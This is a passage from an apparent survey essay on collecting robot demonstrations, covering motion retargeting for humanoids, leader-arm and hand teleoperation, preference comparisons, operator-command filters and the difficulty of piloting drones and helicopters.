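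Real motors still limit what a robot can copy. In tests by Wang and colleagues, flips were unstable on the real robot until the simulation included how much turning force the motors lose at high speed, much as Kang and colleagues found with their one-legged robot. The quality of the recording matters as well. Ma and colleagues compared their own policy with the one from *OmniXtreme* in simulation, using two sets of similar acrobatics. Both policies completed every motion in the set with carefully cleaned recordings. On recordings that had been retargeted but not carefully cleaned, their own policy completed 91% and the *OmniXtreme* policy 36%. The comparison comes from a competing team, but a gap that large suggests that success has often depended heavily on cleaning the recordings.

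Neither team collected any comparisons. A person can now demonstrate a backflip and a real humanoid robot can copy it, usually on the first attempt.

### The cost of recording people at work

A flip involves contact only with the floor, but when a robot has to handle objects, a small error in copying can ruin the attempt. In *EgoHumanoid-V2*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded people closing a laptop, opening a fridge, pulling a curtain and pushing a drawer shut with one foot. The people wore a camera at the neck and sensors on the body, and needed no robot. The team then used the converted recordings to train policies for a real G1.

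At first, a simulated robot followed the recorded body movements directly. Its hand or foot ended up 11 centimetres from the target on average, and policies trained on the result completed no stages of the laptop and fridge tasks. The researchers then adjusted the joint angles to bring the hand or foot closer to its target. Over several rounds, they ran the movement in simulation, measured the remaining error and corrected for it. The average error fell to 3.4 centimetres, and the average share of stages completed across all four tasks rose from 21% to 52%, with three stages per task and 20 attempts.

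For the laptop and the curtain, Chen and colleagues also collected demonstrations by teleoperation and measured the labour each method took, including setup and repairs. Teleoperation needed one person to control the robot and another to reset it and the scene. A teleoperated demonstration took 141 person-seconds on average, and a recording of a person took 33, or 76% less.

But the policies needed more recordings than robot demonstrations, and most of the saving disappeared.

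| Task | Training data | Score | Labour saved by recording people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 50 robot demonstrations | 63% | |
| Laptop | 100 recordings of people | 48% | 31% |
| Curtain | 50 robot demonstrations | 57% | |
| Curtain | 200 recordings of people | 53% | 27% |

The gap on the curtain task is only two stages out of 60, which could easily be chance. The gap on the laptop task is larger, and 200 recordings raised the score only to 53%, still ten points below the policy trained on robot demonstrations. A robot demonstration of this task took 2.92 times as much labour as a recording, so the 200 recordings would have taken about 37% more labour than the 50 robot demonstrations. Recording people takes less labour per demonstration, but whether it takes less to reach a given level of skill depends on the task, and the team tested only two.

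### Where recordings stop helping

Recordings of people are least useful for bodies with no human counterpart. Sometimes animals can provide the demonstrations instead. Peng and colleagues mention work from 2011 that used videos of dogs to train four-legged characters, with people marking the gaits and body positions by hand. For *DeepMimic*, artists drew the key poses of a walking dragon with 79 degrees of freedom, and the simulated dragon learned to walk almost exactly as drawn. A demonstration can therefore sometimes be made without a body that can perform it, but someone must still specify the movement in detail, which ordinary users could not do for Kadokawa and colleagues' four-legged robot.

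Recordings also leave out forces. A video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses, so someone pushing against a stuck door looks much like someone leaning on it. The moment of contact can be unclear too, and the system that Shi, Wen and colleagues (2026) built to convert videos for robot grippers has to infer it from how far the fingers have closed and whether the object has started to move. *BRACE* (2026) adds the missing force as a separate command to the robot, between 3 and 9 newtons per hand in its tests, or roughly the weight of 0.3 to 0.9 kilograms.

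Some heavy or forceful work is still possible despite this gap. *Workhorse* (2026) describes a real G1, trained on human data, that carries boxes to a shelf, pushes a 14-kilogram suitcase and catches a box in flight. The success rates come from simulation, so the real-robot tests establish only that the robot can do these tasks.

Recordings of people contain only movements that a human body can make. If a robot's waist could turn in a full circle, the robot would never learn to do so by copying a person. It would even be penalized for trying, because every departure from the recorded pose lowers the reward.

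A second score, for completing the task, can loosen this restriction. Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to throw a ball at a target, using a recorded baseball pitch. When rewarded only for copying the pitch, the humanoid hit the target 5% of the time. When it was also rewarded for hits, it departed from the recording where it needed to and succeeded 75% of the time. With the reward for hits alone, it succeeded 93% of the time, but by running towards the target with the ball in its hand. Rewarding it for copying the recording kept the movement recognisable as a throw but lowered the success rate.

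Whether a robot hits a target is easy to measure. But if it has to move better than any person and nobody can define "better", a recording of human movement can only give it a reasonable start, and further improvement depends on someone judging its attempts.

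## Controlling jointed robot arms by hand

Most adults can pour water or plug in a cable, but making a robot arm do these things is much harder. People have usually demonstrated such tasks by steering the arm, which was slow and clumsy with the standard controls.

### Too many joints for the controls

Placing a gripper takes six numbers: three for its position and three for its orientation. An arm with seven joints has one more than it needs, so its elbow can swing while the gripper stays still. A human arm can do the same with the palm flat on a table. The spare joint helps the arm reach around obstacles but gives the operator one more thing to control. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, point out that a demonstration has to supply the pose of the whole arm at every moment, with each pose following smoothly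 from the one before.

Operators can steer just the gripper and let software work out the joint angles needed to reach each position. But in some poses, called singularities, the joints line up so that the gripper cannot move in a certain direction, and the software often fails near these poses. Operators who watch only the gripper may also swing the arm's elbow into something.

Even then, six numbers are more than most keyboards and joysticks supply at once, so the operator must switch between modes that each control a few movements. Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016), in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, measured how much time this switching takes. They studied assistive arms with six joints and a gripper, which people with disabilities can mount on a wheelchair. The joystick tilts in two directions and twists, so it supplies three numbers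 at a time. Buttons switch it between moving the hand, turning the wrist and working the fingers.

Six able-bodied people used one of these arms to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar. On average, they spent 17.4% of their time changing modes while the arm stood still. Each person switched modes more than 100 times over about half an hour but didn't get noticeably faster at it. Three people who used such an arm every day found switching slow and tiring. They often gave up on basic tasks such as eating and relied on a caregiver instead.

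The operator also can't combine movements from different modes, a problem the 17.4% doesn't measure. Pouring from a pitcher requires the hand to move and tilt at the same time, but this joystick can only do one at a time. One participant complained that "circular motion is hard."

Mode switching can also change what people demonstrate. In another experiment by Herlant and colleagues, five people steered a simulated robot to a goal, using one mode for horizontal movement and another for vertical. The shortest route went through a tunnel but required more switching. Nearly everyone took the tunnel when switching was instant. When each switch took a second, some people went around the obstacles instead. A system trained on those recordings might infer that people dislike tunnels, when they were only avoiding the extra switches.

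### Moving the arm itself

Operators can avoid mode switching by taking hold of the arm and moving it through the task, which sets all the joints at once. The arm's weight is less of a problem now that many arms have gravity compensation, in which a computer calculates how hard gravity pulls on each part of the arm and the motors push back by the same amount. But a heavy arm still takes effort to start and stop, and the operator also has to overcome friction in its gears. *ALOHA Lightning* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives these as the main reasons why fast movements have been hard to record this way.

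Policies often learn from camera images, which show the operator's hands during demonstrations but not when the robot works alone. Yao and colleagues blacked out the parts of each image where the hands would be, which raised the robot's success rate at fitting a battery into a remote control from 75% to 85%.

Jain and colleagues asked users for less than a full demonstration. They worked with two robots with seven-joint arms and planning software that could already move them without collisions. The software lacked information about how people wanted objects handled, such as keeping a knife well away from people and a carton of eggs close to the table. Users watched the motions the software generated and picked a better one, or took hold of the arm and corrected one point along its path.

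Five students trained one of the robots on ten grocery-checkout tasks. They spent an average of 5.5 minutes on each task, making about three choices and two corrections, with more corrections on difficult tasks. They never had to demonstrate a whole motion, but this worked only because the planner could already produce motions worth choosing between.

### One demonstration and fifteen comparisons

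*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) presents DemPref, a method that uses demonstrations first and then comparisons, as Bıyık and colleagues recommend. Palan and colleagues considered comparisons more accurate than demonstrations.

The method assumes that the person's score for a motion is a weighted sum of a few measurements. For reaching a goal, the measurements were the gripper's distance from the goal, its height above the table and its distance from an obstacle. The learner only had to estimate the weights.

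At first, it treats every set of weights as equally likely. After a demonstration, the probability of each set becomes proportional to

exp(β × the demonstration's score under those weights),

where β is how reliable the learner assumes the demonstrator to be. Suppose β is 1 and a demonstration scores one point higher under weights A than under weights B. A then becomes 2.7 times as likely as B. The learner next asks about pairs of motions, choosing them so that either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights. It updates the probabilities using much the same formula as in the backflip experiment.

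Palan and colleagues first tested this in simulation, where software produced the demonstrations and answered the comparisons. They measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones. The learner did as well with one demonstration and 10 comparisons as it did with 20 to 35 comparisons and no demonstration.

| Simulated task | Comparisons needed without a demonstration | Comparisons needed after one demonstration |
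|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 30 | 10 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 35 | 10 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 20 | 10 |

Three demonstrations worked better than one for the spacecraft and, early on, for driving. For the arm, three worked worse than one but better than none. The researchers attribute this to good demonstrations being harder to produce for the arm, so that several poor ones led the learner to assign high probability to the wrong weights. In the example above, three demonstrations that each favour A by one point make A about 20 times as likely as B. If B is closer to the truth, the comparisons then have to overcome those odds.

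Comparisons can also make up for a poor demonstration. In a further simulation, the learner included the demonstration among the options it showed the judge and replaced it whenever the judge ranked another motion higher. On the driving task, when the learner started with the worst of 100 demonstrations, ten questions achieved as much as far more than 25 would have without this method. When it started with the best, ten questions achieved only as much as about 20.

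The researchers then asked 15 people to train a real Fetch robot, which has a seven-joint arm. The gripper had to get as close as possible to a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained the robot in two ways:

- **Demonstrations only.** They gave five demonstrations by steering the gripper from a keyboard, and the learner used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the score.
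- **DemPref.** They gave one demonstration in the same way and answered 15 comparisons.

The study then used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a policy on each learned score. Participants watched each policy make three attempts on the real robot, in a different scene from the one used for training. They judged the DemPref robot better at the task and said they would rather use that system in future. Both results had a p-value of 0.02, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the two systems were equally good.

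However, participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Several complained that the software took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, or more than 11 minutes for 15 comparisons. One person also found the comparison questions hard to understand.

The keyboard probably explains part of DemPref's advantage. The researchers chose 15 comparisons for DemPref and five demonstrations for the other system because a simulated person taught both about equally well with those amounts. DemPref did better with real people, which suggests that their demonstrations were worse than the simulated ones. Several participants also said they had struggled to control the robot.

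But the learner also contributed to the failures. The robot trained only on demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal. In several cases, it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, so when the block was closer than in training, its own scoring favored staying away. Palan and colleagues expected more varied training scenes and better measurements to fix this. Their study is good evidence that comparisons improved this system, but it can't separate the keyboard's effect from the learner's.

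### When people don't want what they demonstrate

Better controls would not help in the earlier example, where people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested for this preference with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove for 15 to 20 minutes. In a later session, they rode as passengers through four test drives, each in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers did not tell them that one style was theirs, and changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to make it harder to recognise.

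On average, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.01), but the difference was statistically significant in only two of the four drives. In another drive, several participants had been more cautious than the defensive car, and their average choice was more aggressive than their own driving. So whether people want a car to drive more defensively than they do depends on the situation.

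In each drive, 80% to 93% of participants preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% had misidentified which style that was. If these people had asked for a car that "drives like me", the researchers would therefore not have learned what they wanted.

A person can drive defensively on purpose, and Basu and colleagues created the defensive style from such a demonstration. So although the researchers concluded that people might not be able to demonstrate the style they want, the participants' problem was that they didn't know which style they would like as passengers until they had tried it. Comparisons suit this problem because people judge the behaviour as they would experience it. The experiment was small, though, and the simulator didn't move, so participants couldn't feel the car brake or turn.

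### Leader arms

In 2023, two research teams published much cheaper ways to control a robot arm precisely. Both used a leader arm, which the operator moves by hand, and a follower arm, which does the task. Sensors read the angle of each joint in the leader, and the matching joint in the follower moves to the same angle. The operator controls every joint at once without pushing the follower by hand.

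*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes ALOHA, a system with two leader arms and two follower arms, built for under $20,000. Each follower has six joints and a gripper. Because the leader's joints match the follower's, software doesn't have to calculate joint angles from the gripper's position, which avoids the failures near singularities. The leader's weight turned out to be useful because it kept operators from moving too fast and damped small hand tremors.

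Operators used ALOHA to thread cable ties and push memory modules into a computer. After training on about 50 demonstrations per task, or roughly ten minutes of recordings, the robot succeeded 80% to 90% of the time on tasks such as inserting a battery and opening a small cup of sauce.

ALOHA still needs a second robot arm for every arm that does the work, and a second industrial arm can cost $30,000. *GELLO* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the second arm with a half-size, 3D-printed copy that costs less than $300. It has versions for three common arms, two of which have seven joints. On those two, the operator controls the spare seventh joint directly by moving the copy's elbow.

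To test GELLO, Wu and colleagues asked 12 people with no professional training to carry out five tasks with a pair of robot arms. After up to five minutes of practice with each device, participants succeeded in 92% of attempts with GELLO, 72% with virtual-reality controllers and 63% with 3D mice, which are knobs that the user pushes and twists. In 60 attempts with each device, the robots hit themselves or each other once with GELLO and five times with the virtual-reality controllers. The arms had six joints, so the test did not measure GELLO's advantage on seven-joint arms. GELLO also doesn't let operators feel how hard the robot is pressing.

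Leader arms address the problem that Palan and colleagues' participants had with the keyboard. If someone repeated that study with a GELLO leader arm, five demonstrations might do much better relative to one demonstration and 15 comparisons. But a leader arm would not have helped Basu and colleagues' participants, who could already control the car.

Speed remains a limitation of leader arms. Yao and colleagues compared policies trained on leader-arm demonstrations with policies trained on demonstrations given by moving the robot's own arms by hand. They used light, low-friction arms, added gravity compensation and attached handles to the grippers. Seven volunteers with little or no experience inserted a battery up to three times as fast by moving the robot's arms directly as with leader arms. Policies trained on the direct demonstrations were also faster and succeeded more often.

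| Task | Trained with leader arms | Trained by moving the robot's arms |
|---|---|---|
| Separating two stacked cups | 75% success, 8.8 seconds | 90% success, 4.0 seconds |
| Inserting a battery | 55% success, 17.9 seconds | 85% success, 5.7 seconds |
| Clearing a table | 90% success, 16.1 seconds | 100% success, 6.8 seconds |
| Tossing a ball and catching it | Could not be demonstrated | 50% success, 1.9 seconds |

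When the researchers had the robot carry out its slow movements at twice the speed, success at inserting the battery fell from 55% to 15%. The ball task had been impossible to demonstrate, but arms with especially low friction and high top speeds made it possible, without anyone having to compare clips.

### What the demonstrations cost

Steering a robot arm is still the most widely used way to collect high-quality demonstrations, according to the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025). The equipment keeps getting cheaper, and simple arms such as the SO-100 have lowered the hardware requirements further since ALOHA, according to *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026). Large laboratories have also built fleets of robots. Google DeepMind's fleet of improved ALOHA robots could collect thousands of demonstrations a day, according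 to *ALOHA 2* (2024).

Labour is harder to reduce, because someone has to control the robot throughout each demonstration and then reset the scene. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), each demonstration took about 48 seconds, including the reset, so 150 took two hours. That is little work for one task, but the total grows in proportion to the number of tasks and demonstrations.

The cost of an hour of data depends on how much of the working time ends up in the recordings. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* reports about 14 minutes of teleoperated data per person-hour, or 4.3 person-hours for each hour of data. If each person costs $20 an hour, the labour comes to about $86. *PyRUA-DataFarm* estimates $290 per usable hour in North America, more than three times as much. Wages and the share of recordings that are usable could easily account for the difference,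 so neither figure is a standard price.

One team collected 14 minutes of data per person-hour by teleoperation, and 45 minutes of video per person-hour by filming people doing the tasks by hand. In *RoboPaint* (2026), trained operators took 2.6 times as long to pick up and place an object by teleoperation as by hand, and up to 5.3 times as long on harder tasks such as folding clothes. Far more human video than robot data is also available. *HumanScale* (2026) describes a single collection of first-person video several times larger than all the robot data it counts.

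It is less clear whether the video is as useful for training a robot as teleoperation. *HumanEgo* (2026) reports that a policy trained on 30 minutes of human video succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 65% for one trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation. It advises people who use its method not to pay for any teleoperation. But when Chen and colleagues trained a humanoid to close a laptop, 50 robot demonstrations worked better than 200 recordings of people.

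These results conflict less than they seem to, because *HumanEgo* compared equal amounts of recording time, while Chen and colleagues counted recordings. People can usually record more repetitions per minute with their own hands than with a robot, and counting recordings removes that advantage. The two teams also used different robots and different ways of converting the video, so one method's results are not enough reason to give up on teleoperation.

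*Real2Sem2Real* reduces human labour much further. A person spends about a minute filming one demonstration and scanning the scene. Software then reconstructs the objects, plans the robot's movements and generates 2,000 varied examples in about two and a half hours. The team tested this on object-placing tasks with a seven-joint arm, which nobody had to steer to produce the examples.

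## Controlling robot hands with many fingers

A leader arm works well because each joint in the operator's device matches a joint in the robot. People usually control a many-fingered robot hand with their own hand instead, through a glove or camera and retargeting software. That is enough for simple jobs. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of control on hands with 16 joints in *TypeTele*. Operators picked up a tennis ball and dropped it into a basket in 95% of attempts, but they never managed to cut a strip of paper with scissors.

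### Why copied finger movements fail

Robot hands rarely have the same shape as human hands. *Dexterous Teleoperation of 20-DoF ByteDexter Hand via Human Motion Retargeting* (Wen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a hand whose fingers have human proportions but whose palm does not, because it has to hold the motors and electronics. The thumb also can't fully oppose each of the other fingers. As with whole-body retargeting, software therefore can't match all of the human hand's joint angles and fingertip positions at once.

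Their software measures 15 lines on the operator's hand, such as the line from the thumb tip to the tip of the index finger. It then looks for the robot joint angles that minimise the sum of

w × (robot's line − target line)²

over all 15 lines, plus a small penalty for sudden movements. The weight w is normally 1. When the thumb comes close to another finger, the weight on the line between them jumps to 200, and the software replaces the measured gap with a smaller one. The robot therefore pinches more tightly than the operator does.

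A robot hand copying a human grasp has to aim for a tighter pinch than the human's pose shows, because the pose doesn't record force. The motors in a robot finger typically push harder the further the finger is from its target position, so a finger whose target is exactly on the surface of a bottle stops pushing when it gets there. Suppose two fingers hold a half-kilogram bottle, which weighs about 4.9 newtons, and the coefficient of friction is 0.5. Each finger must press with at least 4.9 / (2 × 0.5) = 4.9 newtons. If a finger pushes with one newton for every millimetre it is from its target, the target must be about 5 millimetres inside the bottle. Placing the target 5 millimetres too shallow removes the grip, and placing it 5 millimetres too deep doubles the force.

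The direction of the force matters as well as its size. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration*, describe each contact by its wrench, which combines the force f with its turning effect:

wrench = (f, p × f),

where p is the position of the contact on the object. A thumb under the edge of a box's lid pushes the lid open. A thumb a centimetre away, on the front of the lid, pushes the box backwards. The two contacts are in almost the same place but have completely different effects.

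The team used reinforcement learning to train a simulated G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands to repeat 12 tasks recorded from five-fingered human hands. The robot succeeded 22% of the time on average when rewarded for touching objects where the person had touched them, and 92.5% of the time when rewarded for contacts that could produce similar forces and torques.

People using their own hands correct such errors by touch, often without noticing. Zhu and colleagues ran a small pilot study of operators who couldn't do this. The operators watched a video of a task involving a box, a mixer or a waffle iron, then tried to repeat it by teleoperation. The software sometimes distorted their finger positions, especially when they opened their hands wide. They couldn't feel the robot touch the object, and often couldn't see the contact because something blocked their view. They also had no direct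 way to press harder with one particular finger.

The box was especially difficult because the operators had to coordinate the grasp, the timing of each contact and the force. After a lot of practice, they could often get the mixer and the waffle iron to move roughly as they did in the video. But their grasps were fragile, and small errors in where, when or how hard a finger pressed frequently ended the attempt. The researchers explain why attempts failed but report no success rates.

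Wen and colleagues also saw significant mental fatigue in long sessions, though they didn't measure it. Operators got tired because they had to keep each grasp stable while planning what to do next. In one test, an operator put away nine cosmetic items, which included opening and closing a drawer, in under five minutes despite some slips. The researchers concluded that software should keep the grasp stable so that the operator can concentrate on what to pick up and how.

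### How much faster a person's own hand is

In *TeleDex*, Rayyan, Gilles and Cui (2026) measured how much time teleoperation adds. Their operators strapped a phone to one arm, and the phone's front camera tracked their fingers. Seven first-time users practised for two minutes and then completed all three tasks with a real robot hand.

| Task | By hand | By teleoperation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
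| Moving three objects across a surface and back | 23 seconds | 74 seconds | 3.2 |
| Pressing marked piano keys in order | 21 seconds | 76 seconds | 3.6 |
| Opening an egg carton and taking out an object | 7 seconds | 19 seconds | 2.7 |

For the by-hand times, the person worked at a pace suited to a demonstration. The teleoperation times include only successful attempts, so a usable demonstration may take longer to collect once failures are counted. The tasks were also fairly easy, since none required turning a tool around inside the hand.

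A person can avoid much of this delay by wearing a device linked directly to the robot's hand. In *DEXOP*, Fang, Romero and colleagues (2025) built a frame that fits around the wearer's fingers and connects them through rigid links to a robot hand without motors. When the wearer bends a finger, the matching robot finger bends too. The links also carry force back, so the wearer feels pressure and sideways drag when the robot finger meets resistance. In user studies, people worked faster and more precisely with the device than by teleoperation. Policies trained on the device's recordings also performed better than those trained on teleoperation data collected in the same amount of time.

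The wearer can use the device without a robot arm, for example to install a lamp or open a bottle, but the recordings transfer well only if the real robot hand has the same joints as the device. Fang and colleagues therefore designed the device and the robot hand together. Their most capable device has 12 joints, but the one they matched to a real robot hand has only seven. A laboratory that already owns a 22-joint hand can't simply add this device to it.

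Researchers can also record people's bare hands and let the robot find its own contacts, much as humanoids learn flips from recordings of gymnasts. Zhu and colleagues did this for 1,831 two-handed tasks in simulation, using their wrench-based reward, and reached an average success rate of 82%. Training took about two hours per task on one graphics card. Their definition of success was loose, allowing an object to be up to 15 centimetres and 40 degrees from where it should have been. Some of the policies also worked on a real robot with 22-joint hands, opening and closing a mixer in all five trials and turning a plate within the hand in three out of five.

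### Grips that no human hand can make

Copying the operator's hand limits the robot to poses that a person can make, as recordings of whole-body movement do. Some robot fingers bend or spread in ways that human fingers can't, which could help the robot handle a large lid or two objects at once.

Lin and colleagues replaced copying with a library of 30 preset hand poses, including some that no human hand can form. A language model suggests one after looking at the scene and the operator's spoken request. Each preset has an open and a closed version, and the operator moves between them by opening and closing their own hand. If a finger is a fraction p of the way from open to closed, the software sets each of the matching robot joints to

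angle = open angle + p × (closed angle − open angle).

If a robot joint is at 10 degrees when open and 70 degrees when closed, the operator sets it to 40 degrees by half-closing a finger. They don't need to be able to make the robot's pose, or even know what it looks like.

Ten people with varying experience tried the system, each on two randomly chosen tasks. Five of the nine tasks had been impossible with copied poses.

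| Task | Copied poses | Preset poses |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting paper with scissors | 0% | 91% |
| Using a spray bottle | 0% | 87% |
| Pouring from a heavy kettle | 0% | 85% |
| Opening a large box and emptying it | 0% | 95% |
| Holding two objects in one hand | 0% | 70% |

People use scissors and kettles every day, so not all five tasks need an inhuman grip. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures partly to unstable grasps and poor contact, which presets also reduce. Policies trained on the new demonstrations succeeded in eight or nine out of ten attempts at each of these tasks.

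Presets work well when the hand mainly has to squeeze something. They work less well for rolling a screwdriver between the fingers, because the fingers have to take turns letting go and gripping again, and a single path from open to closed doesn't include those movements.

### Leaving contact to a learned controller

Li and colleagues built a system called TeleDexter for this kind of movement. The operator handles an object, such as a screwdriver, while a motion-capture system tracks the object and the operator's fingertips. These positions become targets for the robot. A learned controller then determines how the robot's fingers must move and push the object so that both the fingers and the object reach their targets.

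Each object needs its own controller, which the team trained in three steps.

1. They recorded people sliding, turning and playing with the object. There were 150 recordings of 20 seconds each, or 50 minutes in total.
2. Software converted the recordings for the robot hand. It moved nearby parts of the hand onto the object's surface and pushed out any that had ended up inside it.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the controller in simulation to reach one target from the recordings after another. To reach a target, it had to bring the object within 1 centimetre and 10 degrees, bring every fingertip within 3 centimetres, and hold still briefly.

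The third step took about a day on four graphics cards and used 10 billion simulation steps, which would take the real robot more than ten years at its 30 steps a second. The simulation started with no gravity and increased it gradually, so the controller could learn to move an object before it had to support the object's full weight. It also briefly froze a few joints at random, so the controller could learn to cope with real motors that respond late.

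The controller was free to find its own finger movements between targets, which turned out to be essential. The team trained a second controller to follow the recordings moment by moment, and in simulated tests with a hammer it reached about three targets in a row before failing, compared with 187 for the first. So exact copying can fail even in a simulator, where the operator's eyesight and reactions have no effect.

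Operators made 15 attempts at each of seven tasks on the real robot, using a 22-joint hand. For comparison, they tried standard software that copied their finger positions.

| Task | Copied finger positions | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a cylinder | 7% | 80% |
| Turning a block | 27% | 80% |
| Turning a rabbit-shaped object | 0% | 67% |
| Hammering in two nails and pulling them out | 0% | 67% |
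| Sweeping in two directions with a brush | 0% | 73% |
| Tightening a screw | 7% | 73% |
| Screwing a light bulb in and out | 0% | 87% |
| **Average** | **6%** | **75%** |

According to the paper's abstract, all the baselines consistently fail. This is slightly exaggerated, because copying worked in 6 of the 105 attempts. Two other teleoperation methods failed every time, but one of them may not have had a fair test. It had no official code available, so the researchers had to rebuild it, using their own controller for one part. They also tried an existing system that uses tools without an operator. Its best results were 27% with the brush and 20% with the hammer, each from a different version, and neither version ever completed the screwdriver task.

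Copying the operator's finger positions rarely failed at the start of a task. Operators using this method picked up a light bulb in all 15 attempts and lined it up with the socket in 12, but screwed it in only twice. With the learned controller, they screwed the bulb in and out again in all 15 attempts and failed only twice, when putting it back on the table.

The team then used the same human recordings to train controllers for a four-fingered hand with 16 joints. Operators turned the cylinder in 60% of attempts and the block in 73%. The team did not report how well copying worked on this hand.

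These results depended on a carefully prepared setting. The team wrapped the objects in medical tape to make them less slippery, and the motion-capture system gave the controller the exact position of everything. The hand had no sense of touch, so the controller couldn't detect whether a finger was pressing on an object or sliding across it. Hitting a nail could also knock the hammer out of position, which had never happened in training. A new tool would need another 50 minutes of recordings and another day of training.

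Still, operators could now produce demonstrations that had been almost impossible before. Li and colleagues collected 50 for each of three simplified tasks and used them to train policies that worked without an operator. The policies succeeded in 47% of attempts at installing a bulb, 73% at hammering nails into foam and 40% at sweeping. In the demonstrations, the operator supplied the goals, but the controller produced the finger movements that the policies learned to imitate.

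### Filtering the operator's commands

In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) chose three tasks at which they say skilled operators consistently fail. In the first, a two-armed robot carries a plate of eight small tomatoes. In the second, it passes a marker from one gripper to the other and stands it upright. In the third, it pours wine from a bottle into a glass held by a 15-joint hand. Only the wine task uses a many-fingered hand. The other two use simple grippers.

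Their method, GLIDE, gives an AI coding agent a description of the task and the existing control software. The agent predicts what is likely to go wrong and writes a filter, a program that checks each of the operator's commands and changes the risky ones before they reach the robot. For the plate, the filter treats the two grippers as a single carrier and keeps their heights within 0.8 centimetres of each other. After ten attempts, the agent reviews the videos and recorded commands and rewrites the filter. The researchers did this twice for each task.

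The wine filter shows why the revisions were necessary. The original version had the wrong idea of which way was up for the bottle and the glass, and it prevented the bottle from tilting more than 28 degrees. After the agent fixed this, the operator's wrist turned as far as 103 degrees, but the bottle stopped at about 88, so no wine came out. The final version multiplies any tilt beyond 28 degrees by 1.85. If the operator asks for 60 degrees, the bottle tilts by

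28 + 1.85 × (60 − 28) = 87 degrees.

It also guides the mouth of the bottle towards a point 16 centimetres above the glass and limits how tightly the fingers can close. The success rate was 90% with this version and zero with both earlier ones.

| Task | No filter | Filter written by an expert | Final generated filter | Trained policy with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying tomatoes | 0% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
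| Standing a marker upright | 10% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Pouring wine | 0% | 60% | 90% | 60% |

Each figure comes from only ten attempts. The researchers chose the best of the three versions using the same attempts they report, which makes the generated filters look slightly better than they are, and the operators may have improved with practice. But these problems can't easily explain an increase from zero or one success to between seven and nine.

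The policies learned from both successful and failed attempts but still needed the filter. Without it, they succeeded in 0%, 40% and 40% of attempts, so they had not learned all of the skill that the filter provided.

Song and colleagues point out that operators who couldn't do a task could still immediately say what had gone wrong, such as that the plate had tilted too far or a tomato had rolled to the rim. This supports the idea that people can judge behaviour they can't produce. These comments are also more informative than a preference between two clips, which reveals only which one was better. A comment that the plate tilted too far identifies what to fix, and a programmer can turn it into a rule straight away. In the experiment, though, feedback from the operators was optional, and the coding agent diagnosed the failures from the recordings.

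### Have comparisons trained such hands?

None of the systems described above learned to control a hand from people's comparisons, partly because success is often easy to check without comparisons. Anyone can see whether the bulb lights up or count the tomatoes left on a plate. In a simulator, a short formula can measure how far an object is from the desired position and angle.

Reinforcement learning can train a hand without demonstrations or comparisons. Li and colleagues cite earlier projects in which robot hands learned in simulation to turn objects, spin pens and solve a Rubik's Cube. But experts typically have to design a separate reward for each skill, and Fang and colleagues add that simulations often take a lot of engineering to set up.

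Comparing clips would probably be a slow way to start training, because an untrained hand with 22 joints would drop the screwdriver in most of them. The controller in TeleDexter needed billions of steps, even with recordings to learn from and a score at every step.

Comparisons could be more useful once a hand can already do the task, for choosing between different ways of doing it. Freeform Preference Learning seems well suited to this because it uses separate comparisons for each criterion. A person could prefer the pour in which the glass stayed steadier, even if the other was quicker. The method's gains on six manipulation tasks are evidence that comparisons can improve how a robot handles objects, but they don't show that comparisons could teach a many-fingered hand to hold on to a screwdriver in the first place. Since video doesn't show force, people may also struggle to compare two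 grips unless one visibly slips.

The case for using comparisons here is therefore weaker than the difficulty of the tasks suggests. Operators using a headset that tracked their hands could not feasibly demonstrate pouring wine with a robot hand until the same headset was used with a better filter. A claim that nobody can demonstrate a task with a robot hand is incomplete unless it specifies the control device and its software.

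## Flying drones and helicopters

A helicopter takes only four commands, yet few people can fly one through a loop. The pilot tilts the rotor's thrust forwards or backwards, tilts it left or right, changes its strength, and turns the nose. A four-rotor drone also takes four commands, which set its total thrust and its rotation speed around each of three axes. If each is updated 50 times a second, one second of drone flight contains 4 × 50 = 200 numbers, less than a third of the 660 for a robot hand with 22 joints.

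### Why four commands are hard to give

The commands affect each other. A helicopter has to tilt to move sideways, but tilting leaves less lift to hold it up, so it sinks unless the pilot adds thrust. When it is upside down, the same thrust pushes it towards the ground. The rotor also stirs up the air around it, which makes the forces hard to predict even for engineers. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes equations that worked well near level flight but could be wrong about vertical acceleration by up to three times the pull of gravity during aerobatics.

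Pilots also have very little time to react. Expert drone pilots take 220 milliseconds on average to respond to what they see (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*). At 22 metres a second, a drone travels 4.8 metres in that time, and the gates in one recent race were 1.5 metres wide. The pilots stand on the ground, so they can't feel the drone accelerate or tip over, and their mistakes often end in a crash.

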